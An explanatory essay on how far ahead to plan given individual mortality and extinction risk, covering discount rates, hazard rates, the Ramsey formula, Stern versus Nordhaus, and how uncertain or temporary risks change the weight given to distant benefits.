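# How far ahead to plan when death is certain and catastrophe is possible

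## Horizons, discount rates and survival odds

Many decisions are a choice between a benefit soon and a larger one later. A parent with £10,000 can pay for a child's tutoring this year or invest the money for the child's thirties. A charity can treat sick people now or fund research that may yield a vaccine in twenty-five years. A government can mend roads or build a flood barrier that will mostly protect people not yet born. Economists and philosophers share a set of tools for such choices, but two facts complicate their use. Everyone now alive will probably be dead within about a century. A catastrophe or a transformation of human life may also come well before then and prevent the later benefit or make it irrelevant.

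The horizon of a decision is how far into the future a person takes its effects into account. People disagree widely about how long it should be. Some would settle most choices by their effects over the next twenty years or so, while others would look a thousand years ahead or further.

### How far ahead, and for whom

Part of this disagreement is about whose welfare counts rather than how far ahead to look. On a person-affecting view, only benefits and harms to particular people count, taken here to mean people who already exist. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who may exist later also counts, including those whose existence depends on present choices. Someone with a person-affecting view gives no weight to the flood barrier's effects in 2200, however certain, because nobody now alive will be there to benefit. Someone with an impersonal view would need a different reason to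 ignore those effects, such as a belief that civilisation is unlikely to last that long.

The argument "we will all be dead, so it does not matter" therefore depends on the person-affecting view. Even a planner who cares only about existing people has reason to look eighty or ninety years ahead, because a baby born in 2026 has a fair chance of being alive in 2110.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis of extinction risk, separates individual death from human extinction. Let M be the chance each year that humanity dies out, m the chance each year that an individual dies, and b the birth rate. For a planner who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, the weight on each further year shrinks in the long run by the factor (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms multiply to one and the factor is 1 − M, so only the risk of extinction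 lowers the weight on future years.

A planner who counts only people now alive must use (1 − M)(1 − m), because no births offset the deaths. When M is 0.1% and m is 1%, the weight on a benefit a hundred years away is about 0.90 if replacements count and 0.33 if they do not. The 0.33 is too high, because death rates rise steeply with age and almost nobody alive today will be alive in a hundred years.

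### Keynes on the long run

The best-known sentence on this subject, "In the long run we are all dead", comes from John Maynard Keynes's *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923), which favoured varying interest rates to steady domestic prices over defending a fixed exchange rate. The book used the quantity theory of money as taught at Cambridge, as Hawkins (2023) explains in *Keynes's A Tract on Monetary Reform*. According to that theory, prices rise and fall in proportion to the amount of currency in circulation, provided that the public's habits in holding cash and the banks' reserve practices stay the same.

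Keynes accepted that doubling the currency would probably double prices in the end, but he criticized economists who stopped there. In the meantime, habits of holding money and reserves change. Peasants hoard notes, central banks accumulate gold, and people who expect inflation get rid of their cash. By his rough figures, cash in Britain fell by about 14% between October 1920 and October 1922, while prices fell by a third. Prices fell more than cash mainly because the public had begun to hold more purchasing power in notes and bank balances. A forecast based on fixed habits would have missed more than half of the fall in prices.

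His point was that a prediction is of little use to someone who must act now if it comes true only after everything has settled down. He did not propose a planning horizon in that passage or argue that effects on later people do not matter, so a minister could follow his advice about the currency and still build the flood barrier.

### Cut-offs and discounts

A planner can limit a horizon with a hard cut-off, counting every effect up to some date in full and ignoring everything after it. Alternatively, the planner can count all effects but give them a weight that shrinks with each year of delay, at a rate called the discount rate. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), prepared for the British government, sets out the standard formula, in which a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. At 3%, £100 in twenty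 years counts as about £55 today.

A cut-off is simple to apply, but it creates an arbitrary jump at the limit. With a limit of twenty-five years, the charity's vaccine counts in full if it arrives in year 25 and for nothing if it arrives in year 26. Discounting avoids this jump, but its effect compounds. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) gives the example of a planner who approves a project that will produce a benefit in 200 years but rejects one that will produce the same benefit in 300. At 3%, the extra century divides the benefit's weight by about nineteen. Whether this is a fault depends on what the rate represents. According to the same paper, a constant rate may be reasonable if it represents the risk of an unpredictable calamity, such as a war, or of a political decision to abandon the project. In that case the benefit in year 300 is less likely to arrive,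 but a rate with another basis needs a different justification.

British officials have used a discount rate and a cut-off together. The Green Book is the Treasury's manual for judging public projects. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), issued that February, prescribed a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. A benefit in year 20 had a weight of 0.50, and one in year 50 a weight of 0.20. Officials have also had to stop the main calculation at 125 years since 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025).

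The weight at year 125 is just under 3%. For a project that yields the same benefit every year for ever, continuing to discount at 2.5% after that year would have added less than 4% to the total, so the cut-off makes little difference to an ordinary project. It would remove a much larger share of the total for a project whose benefits grow or come late.

The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) described the aim as a "fairer hearing" for transport, housing and similar projects whose benefits take years to appear. The Chancellor confirmed the cut in the autumn Budget, according to the University of York (2026). The cut raises the weight of a benefit in year 30 by about 16%, from 0.36 to 0.41.

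The cut followed the review by Freeman and Groom, who also wanted officials to stop using set rates for effects beyond 125 years. Officials would instead analyse a project's effects on welfare explicitly, because a tiny error in the rate can greatly change the result at very long horizons.

Freeman and Groom also found that the old 3.5% rate raised the question of whose welfare counts. One percentage point of it was an allowance for catastrophe, which they noted combined, in unspecified amounts, existential risk, the risk that individuals die and the risk that a project becomes obsolete. They advised leaving out individual mortality, which fits the algebra for a population in which births replace deaths. A hospital, for example, keeps its value when its first patients die, as long as there are new ones.

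### Hazard rates and survival

A planner who discounts a future benefit for the chance that it never arrives must convert yearly risks into odds over long periods. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event such as death or extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that a person, or humanity, survives for t years. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the exact hazard rate at time t as −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which the survival probability is falling divided by its current value.

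If the hazard has the same value h in every year, that relation has a simple solution:

S(t) = exp(−ht)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula approximates multiplying together the chances of surviving each year. With a 5% risk each year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.95, two years 0.95 × 0.95, and twenty years 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The formula gives about 0.37 because it spreads each year's risk evenly over the year.

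Adding up S(t) over all future time gives the average wait until the event. For a constant hazard, this is 1/h, so a hazard of 0.1% a year gives an average wait of 1,000 years and a hazard of 5% gives 20 years. The event usually comes sooner than that, because a few very long survivals pull the average up. The chance of lasting as long as the average wait is only 37%, whatever the hazard. The chance of survival falls to 50% after about 693 years at 0.1% and 14 years at 5%.

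Under a constant hazard, the expected time until extinction does not depend on how long humanity has already survived. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the average wait is 1,000 years now and will still be 1,000 years if humanity gets through the next 500. By contrast, a person of eighty can expect fewer remaining years than a person of twenty. A constant hazard suits dangers that are equally likely in any year, and people who disagree about extinction often disagree about whether the hazard will stay constant.

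Conservation biologists use the same formula to choose how far ahead to plan for endangered species. *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning* (2008) gives the chance that a species survives for T years as exp(−T/Tm), where Tm is the mean time to extinction. For a single species in stable conditions, the ranking of options is then the same for any horizon, so the conservation measure with the best odds over 20 years also has the best odds over 1,000.

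The horizon starts to matter when the options protect different things. Suppose one measure would double a fragile species' mean time to extinction from 20 years to 40, and another, at the same price, would double a sturdier species' from 500 years to 1,000. Over a 20-year horizon, the first measure raises the fragile species' chance of survival by 24 percentage points, and the second raises the sturdier species' chance by 2 points. Over 500 years, the second measure adds 24 points and the first adds almost nothing, because the fragile species is nearly certain to be extinct by then either way. People at a conservation agency could therefore agree on these numbers and still disagree about which species to help, because they are planning over different horizons.

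### Twenty years or a thousand as a matter of rates

A constant hazard of 3% and a constant discount rate of 3% reduce the weight of a later benefit equally. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) applies this equivalence to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Programmers usually multiply a reward by a fixed factor slightly below one for each step of delay. If the hazard per step is λ, the matching factor is exp(−λ), which is the chance that the task continues for another step. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to a hazard of about 1% and an average of about 100 steps before the end. The program becomes more short-sighted as the hazard rises, even without any built-in impatience.

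The yearly risk of catastrophe adds to the discount rate applied for other reasons, so a planner who estimates a 1% risk and discounts by a further 2% uses a total rate of 3%. The weights below come from exp(−rt), where r is the total rate and t is time in years.

| Total rate per year | Average wait, if the whole rate is a hazard | Weight at 20 years | Weight at 100 years | Weight at 1,000 years |
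|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.000045 |
| 3% | 33 years | 0.55 | 0.05 | about 1 in 11 trillion |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.37 | 0.007 | about 1 in 5 billion trillion |

At twenty years, the choice of rate in the table changes the weight by less than a factor of three. At a hundred years, it changes the weight by a factor of more than 130. At a thousand years, only the 0.1% rate leaves a weight large enough for a planner to notice in an ordinary project.

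Much of the dispute between a twenty-year and a thousand-year horizon can be described as a disagreement about the discount rate. Suppose a benefit recurs every year at the same size for as long as there is anyone to enjoy it. At 5%, the first twenty years carry 63% of the total weight and the first century more than 99%. At 0.1%, the first twenty years carry 2%, and 37% lies beyond year 1,000. Two planners could therefore use the same formula and agree on whose welfare counts, but the one using 5% would find that the next two decades nearly settle the matter, while the one using 0.1% would find them almost negligible.

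The restatement does not cover a planner with a person-affecting view, for whom the weight falls to zero when the last person now alive dies, even if the risk of extinction is nil. The size of the benefit also matters, and the table gives only the weight. At 1%, a benefit a thousand years away outweighs one today if it is more than 22,000 times as large, which may be plausible if it goes to a whole civilisation. At 3%, it would have to be about eleven trillion times as large.

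## Three reasons to count later benefits for less

A 3% discount rate shrinks a later benefit by the same amount whatever the reason for using it, but different reasons lead to different policies. Three donors might each value the charity's vaccine less because it is due in twenty-five years. An impatient donor values it less simply because it comes later, even if it is certain to work. A selfish donor of seventy values it less because she will probably not live to use it. A donor who cares equally about everyone, now and later, values it less only because of the chance that humanity will be extinct by then.

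Most official discount rates also allow for later people being richer. That allowance is unrelated to impatience, death or extinction, so it helps to separate it out before looking at those three reasons.

### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build a discount rate from a formula that goes back to Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which asked how much of its income a nation should save:

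r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on money or goods, and δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which the planner reduces the weight of later welfare. g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. An extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* illustrates η with a thought experiment called the leaky bucket, in which money is transferred from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000 and some of it leaks away. A person who would accept a loss of up to 60% of the money has an η of 1, while a person who would accept up to 40% has an η of about 0.55.

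The growth term, ηg, adjusts for how rich later people will be. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be twice as rich in thirty-five years and a pound will do less for them. If later people turn out poorer, g is negative and the term gives their money more weight. The term applies only to money, since a toothache hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. Ramsey similarly argued that anyone who can borrow and lend at 5% must value £1 now and £1.05 next year equally, but may discount enjoyment at a different rate or not at all.

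The old British rate of 3.5% had three parts. In Greaves's figures for the 2003 Green Book, g was 2% and η was 1, so the forecast that later people would be richer accounted for two percentage points, more than half of the rate. The remaining 1.5 points were δ, which consisted of half a point for impatience and the one-point allowance for catastrophe that Freeman and Groom criticised.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* points out that Ramsey took the future number of people as given. We can use his formula to compare a benefit to the people of 2030 with one to the people of 2130, but not to judge whether it would be good for there to be more people in 2130.

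### The case against impatience

Economists call this kind of impatience pure time preference. It means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, even if it is certain to come. Ramsey set it at zero because he thought discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

Ramsey did discount the future in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper concerned a rate for society, which can differ without contradiction.

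The main argument for a zero rate is impartiality. If the person and the circumstances are the same, it is hard to see why the good done by curing a headache should depend on the year. Greaves traces this view through the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, Ramsey and the economist Arthur Pigou, all part of a British tradition that judged policies by total welfare. Critics have sometimes treated the zero rate as a quirk of that tradition, but Mogensen points out in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that John Rawls, perhaps its most prominent opponent in the twentieth century, also rejected pure time preference.

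Derek Parfit argued the same point about public policy in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. One of his examples was accidental deaths from escaped radiation, which a government's choice of energy supply might cause long afterwards. He also compared a discount rate for time with a discount rate of so many per cent per yard for distance, which nobody would defend.

Another argument, from the economist Tyler Cowen, does not assume impartiality. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected either way. The later life seems plainly better, because it is better for her and worse for no one. A planner with a 1% rate of pure time preference would have to disagree, because a life with a welfare of 105 a hundred years later would count as about 39, against 100 for the earlier life.

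Discounting for impatience also distorts how we weigh the past. If a 1% annual rate applies to all dates, a death in 1926 was about 2.7 times as bad as a death in 2026. A planner can avoid this by discounting only the future and treating past and present equally, but will then have foreseeable regrets. Greaves illustrates this with Ben, who likes every doughnut equally but cuts the weight of a future one by 60% for each day of delay. On Monday he must choose between one doughnut on Tuesday, which he weights at 0.40, and two on Wednesday, which he weights at 0.32 together. He chooses the single doughnut. By Wednesday both days count equally for him, and he wishes he had chosen two. He has learned nothing new, and on Monday he could have predicted the regret. Greaves adds that this is a milder problem than a plan Ben would try to reverse halfway through, since by the time he changes his mind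 there is nothing left to decide.

### The case for some impatience

One objection to a zero discount rate comes from the mathematics of infinite futures. If humanity lasts for ever and every year counts equally, one unit of welfare a year and two units a year both add up to infinity, so comparing totals cannot rank the second future above the first. The economists Tjalling Koopmans, in 1960, and Peter Diamond, in 1965, proved more generally that treating all dates equally conflicts with other conditions that a sensible ranking of infinite futures might seem to need. Any positive discount rate avoids the problem by making the total finite, provided that welfare in a year never exceeds some fixed limit.

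One reply comes from Lars-Gunnar Svensson, who showed in 1980 that equal treatment is consistent with a complete ranking if one drops continuity, roughly the demand that very small changes in a future should not produce jumps in its rank. Others reply that the human future is finite in any case. Partha Dasgupta argues that any positive rate, however small, satisfies the theorems, which is the most damaging reply for anyone who hopes to use them to justify a rate of 1% or 2%. Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, which would make no visible difference over any period that a planner could care about. A small yearly risk of extinction would also make the expected total finite without any impatience, as long as population did not grow fast enough to offset it.

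A more practical objection is that a zero rate demands enormous saving. Ramsey found this himself. In his theory, a community should save until it reaches the highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and at each moment the following should hold:

amount saved × value of an extra pound = Bliss − present enjoyment

Ramsey gave the example of a family with £500 a year, for whom Bliss was 8 units of enjoyment. If the family spends £200, it enjoys 3 units, which is 5 short of Bliss. At that level of spending, an extra pound adds about a sixtieth of a unit, and £300 of saving times one sixtieth is also 5. The family should therefore save £300. Ramsey conceded that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Kenneth Arrow later calculated that a zero rate could require people to save over two thirds of their income.

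Moral theories are usually criticized as too demanding when they ask the rich to sacrifice for the poor. Greaves observes that in this case people today would sacrifice for future people who are likely to be richer than they are, which makes the demand harder to accept.

But the result depends heavily on η. In the simplest model, where all income comes from capital with a constant return and welfare is not discounted, the best share of income to save is 1/η. An η of 1.5 gives Arrow's two thirds, while an η of 3 gives one third. Dasgupta and others conclude from the high figure that economists have set η too low, and so given too little weight to the fact that later people will be better off. Faster technical progress also lowers the required saving. The objection therefore shows that something in the model needs to change, but not necessarily δ.

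Cowen and Parfit also replied in 1992 that counting later welfare equally does not commit anyone to maximising total value whatever the sacrifice. Most people think they may spend money on their own children even when a stranger would gain more from it, without concluding that the stranger's welfare matters less. Similarly, we can limit how much the present generation must give up without counting later welfare for less.

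Special concern for those close to us might, however, support discounting more directly. Nicholas Stern, who set his own rate for impatience at zero, called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ that had "some traction". Mogensen develops the argument as "discounting for kinship". People may favour their children over strangers, their grandchildren somewhat less, and later descendants less again. If this extra concern halves with each thirty-year generation, it implies a discount rate of about 2.3% a year.

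Parfit had objected that special ties do not excuse inflicting grave harm, so such a rate could not apply to deaths from pollution or radiation. He also argued that the rate would have to decline over time. At a constant 2.3%, a descendant three hundred years away would count for about a thousandth as much as a child, and eventually our own descendants would count for less than strangers do now, which is absurd.

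Mogensen answers the point about harm with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Many people would divert it, but they would have a much stronger reason not to if that one person were their own child, so personal ties seem to affect the morality of harm. He adds that a large policy changes who will be born. After a few centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the alternative policy, and on some accounts a policy cannot harm people who would otherwise never have existed.

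Mogensen himself stresses that kinship gives a person a reason to favour a grandchild over a great-grandchild, but no reason to favour a stranger in 2030 over a stranger in 2230. Most of the people a government or charity affects are strangers to any given official or donor. Mogensen answers that a decision such as climate policy belongs to humanity as a whole, and that everyone now alive may share a collective reason to favour the generations nearest to them. The argument for discounting strangers' welfare depends on this claim, which goes much further than the ordinary thought that parents may put their children first.

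### One's own death

A person with no impatience may still discount later benefits because she might die. In the standard treatment, Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), a consumer multiplies the enjoyment from spending at each future age by her chance of being alive at that age. If she has no wish to leave money to anyone, spending after her death has no value to her. A constant 2% yearly risk of death therefore has the same effect on her plans as a 2% yearly rate of impatience.

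Econ-ARK's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* assumes that the risk of death never changes with age, so someone who has lived a thousand years is no more likely to die next year than a newborn. Everybody therefore has the same horizon, fifty years if the yearly risk is one in fifty.

Yaari's more surprising result is that a fair annuity can remove the effect of mortality on how a person spreads her spending over time. Suppose fifty people each have £100,000 and a 2% risk of dying in the coming year. An insurer pays each of them £2,000 a year, on top of normal interest, in return for keeping the savings of those who die. On average one of the fifty dies each year, and that person's £100,000 covers the fifty payments. Someone with no heirs to provide for loses nothing and earns an extra 2% a year on her savings for as long as she lives.

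In Econ-ARK's model, a person's spending grows each year at the return on her savings minus her total discount rate. If the normal interest rate is 3%, someone with 1% of impatience, a 2% risk of death and no annuity spends the same amount every year, because 3 − (1 + 2) is zero. With the annuity, her return is 5%, so her spending grows by 5 − (1 + 2), or 2% a year. An immortal person with the same impatience would also choose 2% growth, since 3 − 1 is 2. The risk of death makes later spending less likely to benefit her, but the annuity gives her correspondingly more to spend if she survives.

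Few people arrange their affairs like this. Davidoff, Brown and Diamond, in *Annuities and Individual Welfare*, found that putting all of one's savings into annuities can be best under much less restrictive conditions than Yaari assumed. Their calculations favoured buying a good deal of annuity income even where the available products are imperfect. They suggested that psychological biases may explain why people buy so little. Fear of large medical bills can also be a good reason to keep some money accessible, depending on when the bills are likely to come.

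Mortality explains only a small part of people's impatience. *The Paradox of Doom*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which the average adult discounted at about 33% a year, far above the death rate of any working-age population. Economists who fit models to whole economies usually arrive at a discount rate of around 5%.

An annuity also works only because people die at different times, so the savings of those who die can go to those who live. If everybody died in the same year, nobody would be left to collect, so this kind of insurance cannot offset the risk of extinction.

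### Stern, Nordhaus and the risk of extinction

The best-known discount rate based on extinction is in the *Stern Review*, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern accepted the ethical case against impatience but still set δ at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that something other than climate change would wipe out humanity. He assumed this yearly risk rather than measuring it, and it implies a chance of about 90% that humanity survives a century.

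Stern combined it with an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, for a total rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an American economist who had built one of the leading models of climate and the economy, used a rate of about 5%. Climate damage of £100 a century from now counts as about £25 today at Stern's rate and about 76 pence at Nordhaus's. Stern concluded that large and immediate cuts in emissions were worth their cost, while Nordhaus preferred a gradual increase in effort. Commentators soon traced almost all of this disagreement to the discount rate.

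Pure time preference accounts for the smaller part of the gap. Greaves puts Nordhaus's δ at 1%, with η and g both at 2. On those figures, δ accounts for 0.9 points of the 3.6-point difference, and the growth term accounts for the other 2.7. Mogensen gives Nordhaus's δ as 1.5%, which would raise its share, but most of the gap would still come from different views about how rich later people will be and how much that matters.

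Nordhaus mainly objected that economists can observe the discount rate. He put the real return on capital at around 6%, and argued that even a 4% return would be consistent with Stern's other figures only if δ were 2.7% or η were 3. A planner who ignores market returns may fund a project that yields 2% when another would have yielded 6% and left later people richer. Nordhaus also accused the review of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire", and thought it undemocratic to replace the rate savers reveal in the market with one that suits the planner's ethics.

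The point about returns is partly right, but it conflates two questions that Greaves separates: whether to invest in a project or spend the money now, and whether to invest in that project or another one. If the right discount rate is 1.4%, a flood barrier that returns 3% is better than spending the money now, but worse than another investment that would earn 6% for the same people. Market returns help answer the second question, but they show how much the present generation ought to leave to later ones only if it is already saving the right amount.

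As for democracy, how people trade off their own spending this year and next is poor evidence of how they would weigh their own welfare against that of people not yet born. Even so, some theorists, such as the economist Stephen Marglin, have held that a government should act only on the preferences of its present citizens. Pigou thought it was also a trustee for people not yet born. Market interest rates are not evidence for either view.

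Nordhaus's δ was a time preference, and Stern's was an estimate of risk. A planner who shared Stern's ethics but put the yearly risk of extinction at 1% would have the same δ that Greaves attributes to Nordhaus, but for a different reason. She would lower it if the world became safer, whereas a planner who discounts out of impatience would have no reason to change it in response to new evidence about danger.

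### Combining death, extinction and births

Growiec and Prettner set aside impatience and economic growth to isolate the effects of mortality and extinction. The yearly risk of individual death, m, is constant, as in the perpetual youth model, and so is the yearly risk of extinction, M. Each kind of planner therefore multiplies the weight on a benefit by a constant discount factor for each further year of delay.

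For a selfish person to enjoy something next year, humanity must survive, with probability 1 − M, and so must she, with probability 1 − m. Her discount factor is therefore

(1 − M)(1 − m)

When both risks are small, her discount rate is roughly m + M. It makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or along with everyone else.

The head of a family line who cares about descendants as much as about herself has a different sum to do. Each year the family loses a share m of its members and gains a share b through births, so its size is multiplied by (1 + b)(1 − m). The family's total welfare grows or shrinks with its size, as long as humanity survives, which gives a factor of

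(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births just replace deaths, then for every member who dies before a benefit arrives, there is another to enjoy it. At a death rate of 2.5%, this takes a birth rate of about 2.56%. Only 1 − M is then left, both for the family and for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare.

If the population is growing, the weight on later years depends on whether the planner counts total or average welfare. For example, if the population grows by 1% a year and M is 0.1%, a planner who counts total welfare multiplies the weight by 0.999 × 1.01, or about 1.009, each year. Later years then get more weight than earlier ones, and the sum over all time is infinite. A planner who counts average welfare ignores population growth and multiplies by 0.999. The two methods give the same weights when the population is constant.

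Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" case, after the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase for the view of evolution in which genes rather than individuals compete to be copied. A death removes all of a person's genes, but a birth passes on only about half of each parent's. They represent this by raising 1 + b to a power α (alpha) between zero and one. With a constant population the factor becomes

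(1 − M)(1 − m)^(1 − α)

Children then offset some but not all of the effect of mortality. If α were 1, this factor would be the family line's, and if α were 0, it would be the selfish person's. Like Mogensen's discounting for kinship, it gives less weight to more distant descendants. But Growiec and Prettner offer it as a possible explanation of how human impatience evolved, and explaining how a preference evolved does not justify it.

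The table uses m = 2.5% and M = 0.1%, with births equal to deaths. The value α = 0.5 is only an illustration. The mean horizon is one divided by the yearly loss of weight, so for the selfish person it is 1 / 0.026, or about 38 years.

| Planner | Factor per year | Mean horizon | Weight at 20 years | Weight at 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 0.974 | 38 years | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Genetic lineage, α = 0.5 | 0.986 | 74 years | 0.76 | 0.26 |
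| Family line, or constant population | 0.999 | 1,000 years | 0.98 | 0.90 |

All three planners believe the same facts about death and extinction, and none is impatient. But the selfish person gives a benefit a century away less than a tenth of the weight that the family line gives it. She would still do so if she believed extinction was impossible, because her mean horizon would rise only from 38 years to 40.

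A change in the risks also affects the selfish person and the family line differently. If m rises from 2.5% to 3.5% and births keep pace, the selfish person's mean horizon falls to about 28 years, while the family line's stays at 1,000. If instead M rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, the selfish person's horizon again falls to about 28 years, but the family line's falls to 91. Growiec and Prettner conclude that bad news about extinction should make people with descendants in mind more impatient than equally bad news about their own health, and argue that this impatience can weaken the incentive to prevent extinction. These effects depend on what people believe the rates to be. Beliefs about M are especially uncertain, because extinction can happen only once and has not happened yet.

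The 1,000-year horizon suits a nation better than a household, because the model assumes that the family line is large enough not to die out by chance. A couple with two children cannot rely on that, since one child may die young and the other may have no children. A parent who saves for descendants in the year 2500 should therefore include in her discount rate the risk that her line ends long before humanity does.

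## Risks that are uncertain, temporary or dated

The calculations so far assume that the planner knows the yearly risk of extinction and that this risk never changes. Under those assumptions, a 5% yearly risk leaves the far future with almost no weight in the plan. But a planner may not know the risk, may expect it to fall, or may know in advance when extinction will happen.

The table gives an example of each belief. For an unknown risk and a temporary one, it also shows the answer a planner would get by wrongly using a single constant rate.

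| Belief about the risk | Chance of reaching year 20 | Year 100 | Year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, but equally likely to be 5% or 0.1% a year | 67% | 46% | 18% |
| Shortcut: 2.55% every year | 60% | 8% | about 1 in 120 billion |
| 20% over the first 20 years, then 0.1% a year | 80% | 74% | 30% |
| Shortcut: the early rate for ever | 80% | 33% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| None until a certain end in year 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

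### A constant risk of unknown size

A planner who is unsure of the hazard rate has to average the chances of survival under each possible rate, not the rates themselves. Suppose the planner thinks the hazard is the same every year and is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. Humanity's chance of surviving to year 1,000 is almost zero at 5% and about 37% at 0.1%, so the overall chance is about 18%. Averaging the rates would give a hazard of 2.55% and wrongly make survival to that year look practically impossible.

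The expected hazard then falls over time, even though the true hazard never changes. It starts at 2.55%. If humanity survives 20 years, the 5% estimate looks less likely and the expected hazard is 1.4%. After 100 years it is 0.14%, because a world with a 5% hazard would almost certainly have ended by then.

Almost all of the 18% comes from the possibility that the hazard is very low, so uncertainty makes the far future matter only to a planner who takes that possibility seriously. A planner who gives it only a 10% chance still gets nearly 4% for year 1,000. But with even odds between hazards of 5% and 1%, the figure is about 1 in 44,000.

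The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out a general version in 1998. He wanted to explain how animals and people weigh delayed rewards, which something may destroy before they arrive, as when a rival raids a food store. Suppose the hazard λ is constant but unknown, and the planner's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are more likely than high ones. Averaging the survival curves, by the integral in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, gives

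S(t) = ∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all hazards from zero upwards. With k at 1%, the chance of lasting a century is 50% and the chance of lasting a thousand years is 9%. A known hazard of 1% would give 37% and about 1 in 22,000. The expected hazard after t years is k/(1 + kt), so it halves to 0.5% after a century of survival.

On Sozou's curve, the average wait until extinction is infinite, even though humanity has only an even chance of lasting a hundred years. This is because the exponential distribution allows hazards arbitrarily close to zero. If the planner believes that the hazard cannot fall below some minimum, such as the risk from asteroids, the average is finite.

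### A danger that passes

A high risk may also be temporary. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in the next 20 years, perhaps because of a new weapon that nobody yet knows how to control. If the hazard then drops to 0.1% a year, the chance of reaching year 1,000 is 0.8 × exp(−0.98), or about 30%. If the hazard were 0.1% a year from the start, the chance would be 37%.

A 20% risk of extinction over 20 years is equivalent to about 1.1% a year. A planner who assumed that this rate would continue forever would put the chance of surviving 1,000 years at 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. The average wait until extinction would be about 90 years, compared with roughly 820 years if the danger passes.

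The early danger reduces the weight on everything after year 20 by the same fifth, so it gives no reason to prefer year 50 to year 5,000. Even a 90% chance of extinction in the next 20 years would leave nearly a 4% chance of reaching year 1,000, provided the hazard then fell to 0.1% a year.

The 30% figure depends on that fall in risk. The time of perils hypothesis holds that risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives the present period. It is controversial, but a planner need not be sure of it. A planner who gives it even odds, and otherwise expects the early rate to continue, gets half of 30%, or 15%. At one chance in ten, the figure is 3%.

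### A known end date

If the planner knows that humanity will end in year 200 and faces no risk of ending sooner, every benefit up to that date is certain to arrive. A planner with no impatience therefore has no reason to discount benefits before that date, even in year 199, and gives no weight to anything after it.

Two futures with the same average length can call for different plans. A future that is certain to end in year 100 and one with a constant 1% risk of ending each year both last 100 years on average. A benefit in year 99 counts in full in the first future, but for only 37% of its value in the second. A benefit in year 150 counts for nothing in the first and 22% in the second.

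A project that yields benefits every year loses value as a known end approaches, because fewer years of benefits remain. A bridge that would last a century gives only 30 years of use if workers finish it 30 years before the end. Its builders could foresee this and decide from the start when to stop building bridges.

If the date is only roughly known, the hazard can rise the longer the planner survives. Suppose the end will come between years 20 and 40, with every moment equally likely. The hazard is zero until year 20, when it jumps to about 5% a year, and it reaches about 10% by year 30 because only ten possible years are left. This planner should become more short-sighted as the years pass, whereas a planner facing a constant hazard of unknown size should become less so.

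### Learning and impatience

Suppose the planner who gives even odds to annual risks of 5% and 0.1% has no impatience. If she can have 100 units of benefit now or 120 in twenty years, she takes the 100, because humanity has a 67% chance of lasting twenty years, which makes the 120 worth only 81. But if the choice is between 100 units in year 100 and 120 in year 120, she prefers to wait, because if humanity reaches year 100, it will have a 98% chance of lasting another twenty years.

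Many experiments have found this pattern in people, who mind a delay less when it lies further in the future. Economists and psychologists call it hyperbolic discounting, after curves such as 1/(1 + kt), and often treat it as a sign of inconsistency. This planner's preferences are consistent, because if she reaches year 100 she will have learned that the hazard is probably low and will still prefer to wait.

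Another person might give the same weights to the same delays only because she dislikes waiting. Today she too plans to wait for the 120 units in year 120. But in year 100, a twenty-year delay again cuts the weight to 67%, so she abandons her plan and takes the 100 units, even though she has learned nothing new.

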